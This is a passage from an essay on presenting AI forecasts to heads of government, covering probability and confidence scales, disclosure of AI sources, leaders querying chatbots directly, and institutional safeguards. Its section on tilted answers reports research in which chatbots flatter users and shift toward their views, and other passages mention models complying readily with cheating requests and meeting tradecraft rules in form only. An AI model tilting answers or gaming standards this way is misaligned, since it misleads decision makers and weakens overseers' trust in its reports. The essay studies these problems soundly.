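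The loss of trust might be smaller for a briefer than for a professor or designer. In the warehouse experiment, people trusted the director less partly because using ChatGPT seemed unusual and suggested a lack of commitment. A president already knows that his briefer relays other people's work, so he has less reason to think the briefer has avoided doing his own. None of these experiments tested that situation, or an AI with a proven record of outperforming experts.

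Evidence of accuracy may also help. *The transparency dilemma*, the paper that reports the 13 experiments, found that people who thought AI was highly accurate lost less trust, though they still lost some. A briefer could give the system's record on similar questions along with the label. If there is no such record, the president has good reason to give the forecast less weight, and hiding its origin would prevent him from doing so. A record would also help correct a president who overrates AI and might otherwise give a labeled forecast too much weight.

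Hiding the source is also risky. *The transparency dilemma* found that people who used AI lost more of others' trust when someone else exposed it than when they disclosed it themselves. If exposure reduces trust twice as much as disclosure does, a self-interested briefer gains by hiding the source of a single item only if the chance of exposure is below one half. But a briefer presents many items. If a briefer hides the AI source of 100 judgments, and each has an independent 1% chance of exposure, the chance that at least one is exposed is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The president would then have reason to doubt the other 99, and even judgments that people really had made.

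The chance is probably higher for the most important judgments, because people investigate them. Three weeks after the Maccabi match on November 6, 2025, the home secretary asked the police inspectorate to examine the intelligence behind the force's assessment, according to HMICFRS's *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (2026).

A false label can also make people ignore good analysis, as the invented spy Boniface did with the early Ultra decrypts.

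## How should the machine's uncertainty be put to a leader?

A president who knows that a forecast came from an AI system still needs to know how likely the event is and how good the evidence is. American intelligence officers have argued about how to convey this since March 1951, when the agencies issued an estimate concluding that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility".

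A few days later, as Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability*, the head of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked him what odds the agencies meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. The official was startled, because he and his colleagues had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other members of the board, which had agreed on the wording, what odds they had meant. The lowest answer was 20 to 80 and the highest was 80 to 20. The board had produced 28 estimates before this one, and Kent began to wonder how many of them its members had really agreed on.

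### Words for odds

Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, drew up a table that assigned numbers to a few phrases. "Probable", for example, meant 75%, give or take about 12 points. They wanted analysts to keep "possible" for events whose odds nobody could estimate, and never to put an adjective in front of it. Some colleagues laughed, and others, whom Kent called the "poets", objected that he was giving language a bogus precision. He conceded their point that many readers are poets too and will miss an exact meaning however carefully the analyst expresses it.

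In the 1960s, Wark surveyed 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officials for *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*. More than 80% of each group agreed, to within 10 percentage points, on what "probably" meant. Only about half agreed on "serious possibility". Policy officials also tended to hear lower odds than analysts intended. For "highly likely", the most common answer was 90% among analysts and 80% among policy officials.

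The American and British governments now both have official scales for expressing likelihood. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive also known as ICD 203, sets out the American one. The British scale grew out of one that Defence Intelligence developed in the early 2000s, according to the UK government. *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) contains the current version. It comes from the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), which sets standards for British analysts.

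| American term | Probability | British term | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Remote chance | Up to about 5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely | 55–75% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
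| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% |

If an AI system puts the chance of a border crossing at 42%, the correct term is "unlikely" on the American scale of probability terms and "realistic possibility" on the British one. The British ranges have gaps between them, and a forecast of exactly 50% falls into one. Both scales also lose information. On the American scale, an estimate could rise from 56% to 79% and still be "likely". The loss is worse for rare disasters. If the chance of a surprise attack quadruples from 1% to 4%, the phrase is still "almost no chance".

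*Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2017) found that people understood the official scales of the time less well than scales based on evidence about how readers interpret probability words. PHIA says academic research informed its current terms.

### Probability and confidence

A fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and most people would state that figure with high confidence because they know how coins work and no further research would change the answer. An analyst might give a 50% chance that an army will cross a border because he knows almost nothing about the army. A leader should treat the two figures differently, even though the probability is the same.

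Officials often confuse how likely a claim is with how confident analysts are in that assessment. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, note that analysts and decision makers often struggle to define this kind of confidence. In January 2017, American intelligence agencies judged that Russia had interfered in the 2016 election to help Donald Trump win. The CIA and FBI had "high confidence" in this judgment, and the National Security Agency had "moderate confidence". Friedman, Baker and colleagues, in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, note that the report printed a scale of probability terms but used none of them in its key judgments. Readers could not tell whether the National Security Agency thought the claim was less likely or only that the evidence was thinner.

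The American directive tries to prevent this by forbidding analysts to state a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence. PHIA defines confidence as the soundness and stability of the basis for a judgment. Analysts rate it as high, moderate or low after considering their information, their methods, and how complex and changeable the situation is. They also explain what limits their confidence and, where appropriate, how it could be increased.

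Stability is probably the most useful part of this for a president, because it affects when to decide. Suppose satellite photographs due on Thursday will show whether the army has moved field hospitals to the border. If it has, the AI system's estimate of a crossing will go from 70% to 90%, and if it has not, to 50%. The two results are equally likely, which is consistent with the present figure:

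0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 50 = 70

A president might plan to evacuate an embassy if the machine's estimate of the risk is above 60%. If information due on Thursday could move the estimate across that threshold, he has a reason to wait for it, provided waiting is safe. If nothing due this month could move the estimate by more than five points, he might as well decide now.

Getting similar answers from many runs of the system shows only that the wording of the question made little difference, which isn't enough to call the result "high confidence". The system could return 70% every time because it relied each time on the same lying informant.

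### Do numbers help?

PHIA prefers words to percentages because most intelligence judgments do not rest on quantitative data, and a figure like 55% could look too precise. Mark Lowenthal, a former American intelligence official, makes the same objection in a widely used textbook when he asks what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance "beyond greater conviction".

Friedman and colleagues tested whether such differences carry information. They used 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 volunteers made between 2011 and 2015 in the Good Judgment Project, the tournament that identified the first superforecasters. The 380 questions covered subjects such as elections, economic growth and nuclear tests. The researchers scored each forecast, then replaced it with the midpoint of the range that a phrase covers and scored it again. "Likely" in the American directive, for example, became 67.5%. The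 table gives the median increase in the Brier score, where an increase means lower accuracy:

| What replaced the number | Untrained individuals | All forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| The directive's seven terms | 0.6% | 0.9% | 1.7% |
| Seven equal ranges | 0.2% | 1.2% | 10.2% |
| Low, moderate or high confidence | 3.6% | 7.3% | 54.7% |
| "We believe" and its opposite | 9.9% | 22.1% | 141.7% |

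The averages for superforecasters are much higher, up to 562%, but they are a poor guide because percentages exaggerate small changes in scores near zero. A forecast of 2% for something that does not happen scores 0.0004. Rounding it to 3% more than doubles the score, to 0.0009, although both scores are excellent.

Vague language therefore wastes the most information when the forecaster is good. AI systems now forecast about as well as superforecasters on some short-range questions, so a briefer who turned their estimates into "we believe" would lose much of their value. The directive's seven terms lose very little by comparison. But the calculation assumes that the reader takes "likely" to mean exactly 67.5%, and Kent's experience suggests that readers don't. Replacing 70% with 67.5% worsens the expected Brier score by 0.025², or about 0.0006. If the president takes "likely" to mean 90%,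 the score worsens by 0.04, more than 60 times as much. The best reason to give him a number is that he is more likely to understand it than a word.

Some officials fear that a leader would take a numerical probability too seriously. In 2015 the Defense Intelligence Agency told its analysts that it "does not condone the use of probability percentages" to express likelihood. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) tested this fear in survey experiments with 407 national security professionals and 3,017 online participants. People who received numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions and more open to gathering more information. These experiments did not involve AI, and a machine's number might seem more scientific than an analyst's.

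In the same study, participants who had to estimate probabilities themselves were more overconfident when they used numbers, especially if they were poor judges to begin with. A briefer has better grounds for relaying the machine's tested 70% than for making up a percentage when the president asks for the briefer's own view.

Using words instead of numbers does not prevent overconfidence, though. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, collected 63,130 judgments from 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners. Statements they gave a 90% chance of being true were true 58% of the time. The bias was similar whether they answered in numbers or words, and two minutes of training significantly reduced it. These were quick survey answers, unlike the carefully prepared Canadian forecasts, which tended to be underconfident. But a briefing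 includes quick answers too. If a minister says he is 90% sure that the army is bluffing, he will sound more certain than a machine that gives an attack a 70% chance, and the president may not know whose confidence is better justified.

To answer Lowenthal's question, about ten more events will happen among 100 with a 7-in-10 chance than among 100 with a 6-in-10 chance, and a long enough record will show whether a forecaster can tell them apart. His objection is fair when the source has no such record, or when the briefer reports more digits than the record supports. If the system returns 71.3%, the briefer should say 70%. Rounding to the nearest five points worsens the expected score by at most 0.0006, and about three-quarters of the forecasts in the tournament were already multiples of five. Very small probabilities are the exception, because a briefer who rounds 2% to zero would be telling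 the president that there is no danger.

### What British officials said they would trust

Britain's Joint Intelligence Organisation and GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, commissioned *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024), a study of how to present AI's findings to senior decision makers. Over seven months, Hughes, Carter and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, interviewed or held focus groups with 30 analysts and other officials. They also ran an exercise in which 16 senior officials had to respond to a threat to an election, using invented results from an AI system that sorted material into categories.

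The officials questioned the AI's findings much harder than they normally would other intelligence. They were more willing to believe that AI had detected an event than that it had worked out the cause. They were uncomfortable with a model whose workings nobody could interpret, and wanted confirmation from sources they could understand. They would have used the AI's findings to start an investigation, but not as the sole basis for a high-stakes decision.

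These instincts are reasonable, given how little evidence there is on AI's answers to causal questions. But the demand for confirmation could become a problem with superhuman analysis, which may be most valuable when it reveals something no analyst has noticed. There may then be no human-readable source to confirm it, and a good record on similar questions would have to partly replace that confirmation. The exercise could not show how officials would respond to a good record, because the system was imaginary. The group was also small, and its members knew that researchers were watching.

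The officials' technical knowledge varied widely. Those who had it led the discussion and left the others out of parts of it, and one participant did not feel able to decide at all. Hughes and colleagues therefore recommend a layered approach, in which the main assessment is in plain language and technical details are available on request. They also recommend:

- standard terms for AI's limitations, and guidance on when to mention that analysts used AI
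- training for analysts, decision makers and their staff
- short, optional briefings by technical experts just before major decisions
- a formal accreditation program for AI systems used in intelligence

One part of the scheme would lose useful information. Analysts would reduce a model's technical measures to two, accuracy and past consistency, then combine those into a single "statistical confidence" rating, which would feed into the usual probability term and confidence rating. A minister who heard "moderate confidence" could not tell whether the model was erratic, which calls for a better model, or the evidence was thin, which calls for more intelligence collection.

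There is little public sign of what Britain has adopted. Neither PHIA's March 2025 explanation of its scales nor the Common Analytical Standards it published the same day (PHIA, 2025) mentions AI, though the agencies may have internal guidance. The standards require each judgment to contain a hypothesis, a verbal probability and a timeframe, which would suit a machine's forecast well. American rules now require analysts to disclose AI's role in many cases, but the directive with the probability scale does not say how to express a machine's uncertainty.

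### Two weights for each scenario

A leader who is given only a probability does not learn how much it would matter to be wrong. In its 1990 report on the Soviet war scare, the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board criticized the American intelligence agencies for settling on one explanation of Moscow's behavior. The board wanted estimates on the gravest questions to set out a few complete scenarios and to weight each by both its rough probability and the risk to the United States of wrongly rejecting it.

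The board described three scenarios but gave no figures. With invented ones, its method might look like this:

| Explanation of Soviet behavior | Probability | Harm if wrongly rejected | Probability × harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda to slow the American arms buildup | 60% | 1 | 0.6 |
| A power struggle, or an excuse for economic failure | 30% | 2 | 0.6 |
| Real fear of an American first strike | 10% | 50 | 5.0 |

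The least likely explanation deserves the most attention here, because wrongly dismissing it could start a nuclear war. How precise the forecast needs to be depends on the harm each choice could do. Suppose that scaling back a military exercise does 1 unit of harm, and that going ahead does 50 if the Soviet fear is real and none otherwise. Scaling back is better whenever the probability that the fear is real is above 1/50, or 2%. Analysts don't need to settle whether that probability is 10% or 20%, since scaling back is better either way, but a disagreement between 1% and 4% would affect the decision.

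A large enough harm can justify acting however unlikely it is, so an aide who wants a particular decision can get it by exaggerating the harm. This is harder to do if the briefer states the harm in plain terms, such as how many people might die, alongside the damage a false alarm would do. An AI system can estimate the probability and build up a track record on it, but how much weight the harm deserves depends on the leader's values, which that record doesn't measure.

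The board did not want a debate between rival agencies, more dissents, or assessments with no clear conclusion. It also endorsed an earlier review panel's advice to end every estimate with a list of future developments that could change the judgment. But it thought analysts would provide all this only if policymakers insisted.

### Explaining how the situation works

Boris Johnson struggled with the basic statistics during the pandemic, so better-expressed probabilities might not have helped him much. Hughes and colleagues report that Patrick Vallance, Johnson's chief scientific adviser, said scientists elsewhere in Europe had similar complaints about their own leaders.

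Such a leader may most need an explanation of how the situation works. If infections double every four days, a week's delay multiplies them by 2^(7/4), or about 3.4. Unlike a forecast of the total, this explanation lets a minister see why a decision cannot wait for next week's figures, even if nobody can say how many people will be ill in May. It also lets him reason about a policy that the modelers did not know he was considering.

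In the border crisis, the equivalent might be that most of the army's soldiers are reservists who must go home for the harvest in July, so its government has to attack, reach a deal or back down before then. That suggests the president could keep the talks going until July. The briefer should say whether this account came from the machine or from people who know the country, and which parts someone has confirmed.

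### A half-page brief

Suppose the two states in the border dispute are called Northland and Southland. A written brief for the president could read:

> **Will Northland's army cross into Southland by June 30?** It probably will. Our main AI system puts the chance at 70%, and its answers to five wordings, which we chose in advance, ranged from 60% to 80%. Two other AI models averaged 55% and 75%, but all three used the same reports, so they do not independently confirm each other. The system has a good record on troop movements inside a country: of 64 that it put at about 70%, 44 happened. It has forecast only three invasions, which is too few to judge. Our analysts put the chance at 40% because they think Northland is massing troops to win concessions in the border talks and will send its reservists home for the July harvest. We have low confidence in the basis for all these figures, because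 much of the evidence comes from one new agent. Photographs due on Thursday should show whether field hospitals have moved to the border. The system's figure would rise to about 90% if they have and fall to about 50% if they have not. Ignoring a correct warning could leave 3,000 Americans trapped near the border, while evacuating them on a false one would weaken Southland's position in the talks. Nobody could check whether the agent is telling the truth, whether Northland's president has decided, or how the system weighed the evidence.

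Reading this aloud would take about a minute and a half, and the item is unlikely to get much longer than that. If the president has only ten seconds, the briefer could say, "The machine's estimate is 70%, our analysts' is 40%, and we'll know more on Thursday."

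## Should leaders question the machine themselves?

A president who hears that the machine's estimate is 70% may want to ask the machine why, or what would happen if he sent troops. He could do this without a briefer. Several leaders already consult commercial chatbots on government business, and an Australian report describes how ministers might query classified intelligence in the same way.

### The case for removing the briefer

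Every retelling can change a judgment, as happened before the Bay of Pigs. A president who reads the AI system's own answer avoids at least one retelling and no longer depends on a briefer with a career to protect. In Crawford and Sobel's model, such a briefer could credibly send only vague messages.

Leaders who question the system themselves also get much faster answers to follow-up questions, which helps because people often don't know what they want to ask until they have heard the first answer. Suppose the president asks whether Northland's army would still cross the border if Southland's allies held a military exercise there. A briefer might promise an answer for the next morning, but the system would answer in seconds, and the president could then ask about a smaller exercise, or one further from the border.

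The Strategist's *Australia's intelligence community can't meet the AI age with an analogue product* (2026) summarizes *Reading the Room*, a report by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute. In one of the report's scenarios, ministers and officials query intelligence holdings through a secure AI interface, which generates new and "potentially unmediated" judgments. In others, AI tailors products to each reader, or automatically removes secret details so reports can go out sooner. The report's main argument is that intelligence will lose influence if it reaches busy ministers too late or in a form they don't use.

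Anne Neuberger, a former American deputy national security adviser, proposed something similar in January 2025. The Strategist describes her idea as a chat interface to thousands of finished assessments, with answers that cite their sources. This would be safer than the Australian scenario, because analysts would already have reviewed the judgments the system drew on. It would also be less useful the morning after a new event.

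James Ancell, who led a foresight team in the UK Cabinet Office, described a "Self-Service" future in the Government Analysis Function's *How AI will reshape government analysis*. Ministers would use analytical systems directly, and analysts would maintain the systems and write fewer reports. Ancell points out that ministers will not get more time to read just because AI can produce a paper in seconds. That is a reason to let them ask the system for only the paragraph they need.

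The Institute for Government, a British think tank, says ministers who can ask a language model as well as an official about a new topic should be better able to challenge their officials. But they could pick up superficial talking points and become too attached to them, and their staff would find it harder to decide which information deserves ministers' attention first.

Fast follow-up questions are useful, but also risky in another way. The president's follow-ups are mostly about what would happen *if* he acted, which AI systems forecast less well. Within a minute he could move from a type of question the AI has a good record of answering to one where it has no record, and the answers would look equally authoritative.

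### How leaders already use AI

Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said in August 2025 that he often used AI for a "second opinion". *AI in government?* (Thanh Danh, 2025) quotes him as asking what others had done and whether "we should think the complete opposite". Asking for the opposite view is one of the better ways to use a system that tends to agree with its user. He said other members of his cabinet also used AI in their daily work. His remarks caused a backlash, according to *Sweden's prime minister uses ChatGPT. How else are governments using chatbots?* (Min, 2025).

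British ministers have differed on using chatbots for their work. Peter Kyle, a former technology secretary, used ChatGPT for policy advice and to ask which podcasts he should appear on. Tech.eu's *AI minister shuns ChatGPT for ministerial business* (2026) reports that Liz Kendall, who succeeded him in September 2025, had not used chatbots for ministerial business, according to a freedom of information response. Kendall had told the BBC that she used AI personally but not at work.

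President Trump told reporters in September 2026 that he used AI. When they asked how, he replied, "Well, I don't want to tell you that," as Han (2026) reports in *Lee showed how he uses AI. Trump isn't telling*. Nobody outside the White House can tell whether he asks it about policy. Most public evidence of how leaders use AI comes from what they choose to disclose. AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* focused on government officials partly because more information is available about them under transparency rules than about many politicians and advisers.

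The most detailed public case comes from South Korea. President Lee Jae Myung wanted the heads of two new agencies, one for investigating serious crimes and one for prosecutions, to attend Cabinet meetings. Critics said this would undermine the agencies' neutrality, since they might have to investigate the president or his ministers. On October 21, 2026, Lee published an answer from Google's Gemini under the heading "I asked Gemini". According to *Why Gemini is at the center of Korean politics* (Yi, 2026), the answer was that the critics' position contradicted the Government Organization Act, which places the agencies under the president's authority.

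Lee's opponents then asked Gemini too. One got a warning that attendance could make the agencies seem less independent. Another told a parliamentary audit that, according to Gemini, regular attendance was inappropriate. Na Kyung-won, an opposition lawmaker, accused Lee of getting "a biased answer through a biased question". The opponents' answers do not necessarily conflict with Lee's, because a president can have the legal power to do something unwise. But each politician could publish the answer that helped their case, and the public could not see what else they had asked.

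Lee said he already knew the answer and had cited Gemini to show that the criticism contradicted basic facts. His office said he was checking the law, not asking AI how to govern. If so, he was using the machine to support a position he already held rather than deferring to it too much.

Published accounts disagree about whether Lee or Gemini wrote a passage calling the critics' argument "sophistry". *President uses Gemini to defend plans to invite prosecution chiefs* (Son, 2026) attributes it to Lee, while a Chinese account, 观察者网's *事关国政，李在明：我问过AI了* (2026), attributes it to Gemini. The Chinese account also reports that the newspaper *Chosun Ilbo* asked Gemini whether the practice was right, and Gemini answered that such officials do not normally attend.

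### Answers tilted toward the user

Direct access works best if the AI reports what it finds, whoever is asking. In *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice*, Egorov and Sonin (2026) model an AI that knows more than the user about some fact that matters to the user's choice. The AI tilts its answers toward what the user would like to believe, because its objective combines accuracy with the user's perceived welfare, roughly how well off the user feels with the advice. It distorts to please the user, unlike the adviser in Crawford and Sobel's model, who distorts to get a different decision.

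A simple formula with invented numbers can illustrate the effect. Suppose the evidence supports a 70% chance of a border crossing. The president expects 50% but, having promised voters that there would be no attack, would like to hear 10%. Suppose the system starts from his expectation, moves six-tenths of the way toward the evidence, and adds a tilt of two-tenths of the gap between his expectation and his wish:

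50 + 0.6 × (70 − 50) + 0.2 × (10 − 50) = 54

If the president takes the 54% he hears at face value, he mistakes the system's accommodation of him for information about the army. Egorov and Sonin show that users who underestimate how much the system accommodates them can become more polarized and more radical.

A president who knew both weights could work back to 70%. He would add the 8 points of tilt to get 62, then divide the 12-point movement from 50 by 0.6 to get 20. But answers also vary with the wording of the question. If the wording adds an error of 6 points, dividing by 0.6 turns it into an error of 10. He would remove the tilt but still learn less than he would from a system that responded fully to the evidence. Egorov and Sonin likewise conclude that users who recognize the tilt filter out its predictable part but cannot restore the lost responsiveness.

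The political tilt is weakest when people already believe what they want to believe. In the example, a president who both expected and wanted 50% would get no tilt from his wishes. *Will Talking Politics with AI Unite or Divide Us?* (2026), an article about the model, quotes Egorov as saying that the real problem is people who are torn between what they believe and what they want to believe, especially if they are unsure of the truth. A president who promised that there would be no attack but has begun to fear one is in that position, and he is also likely to want to consult the machine alone.

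Egorov and Sonin also propose a way to measure how responsive an AI is when nobody can change the underlying facts. Testers vary what the user says he wants and what he says he expects, one at a time. With the invented weights, the results would be:

| User's expectation | User's wish | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 54% |
| 50% | 50% | 62% |
| 90% | 10% | 62% |

Each 40-point change moves the answer by 8 points, so the wish and the expectation each have a weight of 0.2. If the answer is a weighted average of the wish, the expectation and the evidence, the weights add up to 1, so the evidence has a weight of 0.6. An agency could run this test in an afternoon, without waiting to see whether the army crossed.

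The test assumes that the AI's answers depend on the evidence. A system that answered 50% to every question would appear to respond only to the evidence, because the user's views would never change its answer. To rule this out, staff would also have to change the documents, for example by removing a file, and check whether the answer changes. Some movement toward the user's expectation can be reasonable, because a president may have information the system lacks, but his wishes are not evidence about the other side's army.

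The model is theoretical, but commercial chatbots behave somewhat like this. *AI Pandering* (2026) used language models to play users with different politics. These simulated users discussed immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety with ChatGPT and Grok without stating their ideology. The chatbots moved toward the user's initial view in 60% to 90% of conversations and expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts. Hiding the president's name from the system might not be enough, because his questions could reveal what he thinks.

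People may also like this behavior. Cheng (2025) found that participants rated flattering answers as better and placed more trust in the models that gave them. In *What Happens When AI Is the President's Advisor?* (2026), the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo warns that AI may amplify leaders' biases by giving them back their own assumptions with the authority of objective analysis. A president can suspect flattery when an aide repeats his view, but he may treat the same view from a contest-winning machine as independent confirmation.

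*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), the best experiment on the subject, gives some reason to worry less. In it, 1,500 participants each did ten tasks from a set of 30, such as dividing money or forecasting the stock market. They said which way they were leaning, then either decided alone or chatted with an AI before deciding. The AI was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's leaning. Yet among participants who had leaned in opposite directions, those who chatted with the AI ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who decided alone. Conlon and Schwardmann also surveyed 249 researchers, 82.3% of whom had expected the opposite.

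The chat also made people slightly more accurate on tasks with a correct answer. A version told to flatter more made people converge less, but it did not push them apart. Conlon and Schwardmann think users expect some flattery and discount it. This matches Egorov and Sonin's users who see through the tilt. It also fits the finding that people who used AI less often converged less. A minister new to chatbots might be at greater risk than one who uses them every day.

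These results do not settle whether presidents should question the machine themselves. Participants had no public promises to defend, and the comparison was with getting no advice, whereas a president can ask a briefer. The conversations also took place in a single session. In simulations by Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, 2026), even a perfectly rational user of a sycophantic chatbot could become dangerously confident in a false belief. A leader who returns to the same question every night is closer to that simulated user than the participants were.

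### Officials as a check on power

A leader who wants to do something unlawful usually needs help from other people, who can ask for the order in writing, delay, resign or tell legislators. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, warn that very capable AI could push a country toward a "despotic Leviathan", a state too strong for its citizens to control, or toward a state too weak to govern. One of the routes they examine is automating decisions that officials now make.

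A briefer plays only a small part in this, but he hears the leader's questions. The emails about the Venezuela assessment became public after worried officials circulated them. If the sender had typed the same request into a machine, perhaps nobody else would have known. The machine might also have complied more readily than a person, as the language models did in Köbis and colleagues' cheating experiments.

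In *Can a president consult an AI oracle?*, a set of answers about the Korean dispute, Bryson (2026) argues that the more powerful people are, the more they need a network that holds them to account. She sees no simple way to monitor whether they use AI well.

But nobody elected these officials. They can use delay to block a lawful policy they dislike, and Gates recalled CIA analysts who set out to prove a secretary of state wrong. The case for letting officials check a president is convincing when they refuse to carry out an unlawful order, but it does not justify keeping a forecast from him because he might misuse it. Letting the president question the machine himself need not weaken officials' ability to refuse unlawful orders if he still needs them to carry out his decisions and they can find out what he asked.

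### Three arrangements

The president could question the machine directly and still keep a briefer in the room. The system would save every question and answer to a record that both of them, and later an inspector, could read.

| Arrangement | Distortion | Laundering | Over-deference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Briefer only | The briefer may reword or soften the estimate | The briefer may hide the machine's role | The briefer can give the system's record, or omit it |
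| Direct access only | No retelling, but the AI may tilt its answer | The president knows the source but can show others only the answer he likes | Nobody is there to question the answer |
| Direct access, briefer and shared record | Tilt and rewording are both easier to spot | Others can see the discarded answers | The briefer can object, if he dares |

The evidence that briefers distort analysis is strong and mostly historical. The evidence that chatbots tilt their answers is experimental and fairly strong, but it comes from commercial products and ordinary users. Which distortion is worse depends on its size. In the invented example, hearing 54% when 70% is right worsens the expected Brier score by 0.16², or about 0.026. When the president took the briefer's "almost certain" to mean 90%, the score worsened by 0.04. The AI would have to tilt its answer by more than 20 points to do more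 harm than that briefer.

*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) bears on over-deference because it compares AI and human advisers directly. Participants decided on a donation after talking to an AI, talking to another person, or getting no advice. They judged the AI more sycophantic than the human adviser but also more rational, trustworthy and convincing. Their donations did not differ. This suggests that leaders might prefer talking to an AI without necessarily following its advice more, though choosing a charitable donation is very different from handling a border crisis.

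The claims about laundering rest mainly on argument, with the Korean dispute as an illustration. Lee named Gemini as his source, which a briefer might not have done, but readers could not see whether it had given him other answers. A full record of the exchange would have shown that. Such a record would also help a cabinet whose members had each questioned the system alone and arrived with different figures. The Australian proposal raises the worry that personalized intelligence could undermine shared understanding in this way.

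No experiment seems to have tested the third arrangement. It could let the briefer correct the weaknesses of direct access as they appear. He could point out that the system has no track record on a follow-up question, rephrase a loaded question neutrally, or mention that the inputs don't include the ambassador's latest cable. Such a briefer could have helped Churchill when he read the decrypted German report from North Africa. Egorov and Sonin's model offers some support for briefing the president before he asks anything, because better-informed users in the model get less tilted answers.

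But a briefer in the room might also talk the president out of a good forecast, much as people made a stronger AI's results worse in Vaccaro and colleagues' review. The briefer might also stay silent when the machine agreed with the president, for the same career reasons that lead briefers to soften bad news. A president who dislikes the record can ask a commercial chatbot on his phone instead. Foreign spies would want the record, since it would show what the president fears and which options he has considered.

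An agency could test all this cheaply by randomly assigning 60 senior officials to the three arrangements, 20 in each. It would give everyone the same invented crisis and tell a third of each group that they had publicly promised there would be no attack. Afterwards it would ask each official to estimate the probability of an attack and say where the figure came from. If the estimates within each group had a standard deviation of about 15 points, the standard error of the difference between two arrangements would be 15 × √(2/20), or 4.7 points. A gap of about 10 points, roughly two standard errors, would be worth taking seriously.

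## Which institutional safeguards have held up?

Governments have built many safeguards around analysis, usually after a serious failure. A safeguard can keep a judgment sound, get leaders to consider it, or protect the people who wrote it, and doing one does not guarantee the others. In 2025 the National Intelligence Council kept its finding on Venezuela despite pressure to change it. But the finding did not stop President Trump from invoking the Alien Enemies Act, and the council's two leaders lost their jobs.

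### Analytic standards

American agencies missed the September 11 plot and then misjudged Iraq's weapons. Congress responded with the *Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004*. It requires finished intelligence to be timely, objective, independent of political considerations, based on all available sources, and consistent with proper tradecraft.

ICD 203, the directive that contains the American probability scale, first appeared in 2007. It turns these requirements into five standards. The last of them, on tradecraft, consists of nine rules. Under the version that ODNI now uses, an analytic product should:

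1. describe the quality of its sources, data and methods
2. express and explain uncertainty
3. separate evidence from assumptions and judgments
4. consider alternative explanations
5. address what the judgment means for the reader
6. argue clearly and logically
7. explain any change from earlier judgments
8. make accurate judgments
9. use images and charts where they help

Agencies regularly grade their own products against the standards, and ODNI reviews products from all the agencies and reports to Congress. The U.S. Code's *Assignment of responsibilities relating to analytic integrity* bars the official responsible for these reviews from helping to write the products.

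It is unclear how much the standards have improved analysis. *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (Hanauer and Connell, 2024) cites a RAND study which found that reports using structured techniques (set exercises such as arguing the opposite case) covered a wider range of possible outcomes than other reports. That fits the rule on alternatives, but reports that cover more outcomes are not necessarily more accurate. There seems to be no public comparison of the accuracy of American forecasts before and after 2007.

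The standards were put to a hard test in 2020 by intelligence on foreign interference in that year's election. Barry Zulauf, the agencies' ombudsman for analysis, had ODNI's graders evaluate products on the subject from January to October as they would any others. The graders found no politicization, but Zulauf found it in emails and interviews about how officials had edited and delayed the same products, according to the report that ODNI (2021) sent to the Senate Intelligence Committee.

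One of those edits shows how the graders could miss it. CIA analysts said the first drafts of a May 2020 memo reflected what the agencies generally agreed on. A revised draft opened with what the agencies did not know, which the analysts thought undermined the warning. The council's chair, who had written the new opening, said setting out the gaps first was good tradecraft. The rule on explaining uncertainty supports that, so a grader who saw only the finished text had little reason to object.

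An AI checker would have the same blind spot unless it could compare drafts. The rules suit AI analysis fairly well. Suppose the agency updates its model overnight, and the estimated chance of a border crossing falls from 70% to 55% although no new report has arrived. The seventh rule would require the brief to explain that the estimate fell because of the update and not because of anything the army did. But a language model can follow several of the rules in form only, for example by listing an alternative explanation that had no effect on its estimate. The rule on accuracy is harder to satisfy this way if someone scores the forecasts.

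### Recorded dissent

Agencies that help write a National Intelligence Estimate can dissent from all or part of it. This practice is much older than a 2004 law that required alternative analysis after the intelligence failure on Iraq. The dissents on Iraq's aluminum tubes preserved a sound judgment, but few members of Congress read the arguments behind it.

A dissent from October 2020 had a better outcome. Two senior analysts on the National Intelligence Council wrote a memo with alternative views on possible Chinese influence on the election. CIA managers pressed the council's acting chair and several of its officers to withdraw their support. Some of these officers were on loan from the CIA and would eventually have to return. ODNI published the memo anyway. But ODNI's director, John Ratcliffe, agreed with its concerns, so the episode does not show that a dissent would survive if the director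 opposed it.

In Israel, any military intelligence analyst can write a "different opinion" memo disputing his own department's conclusions. Kuperwasser (2007), who was responsible for Israel's national intelligence assessment until 2006, reports in *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms* that analysts seldom do. He suggests that the official assessment may already include their opinions. They may also have worried about their careers, though he says senior officers did not criticize people who wrote such memos.

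An agency can easily record dissent from an AI system by keeping every run and every other model's answer. Getting anyone to read it is harder, so the briefer should give the best reason for the disagreement and explain what evidence would settle it.

### The analytic ombudsman

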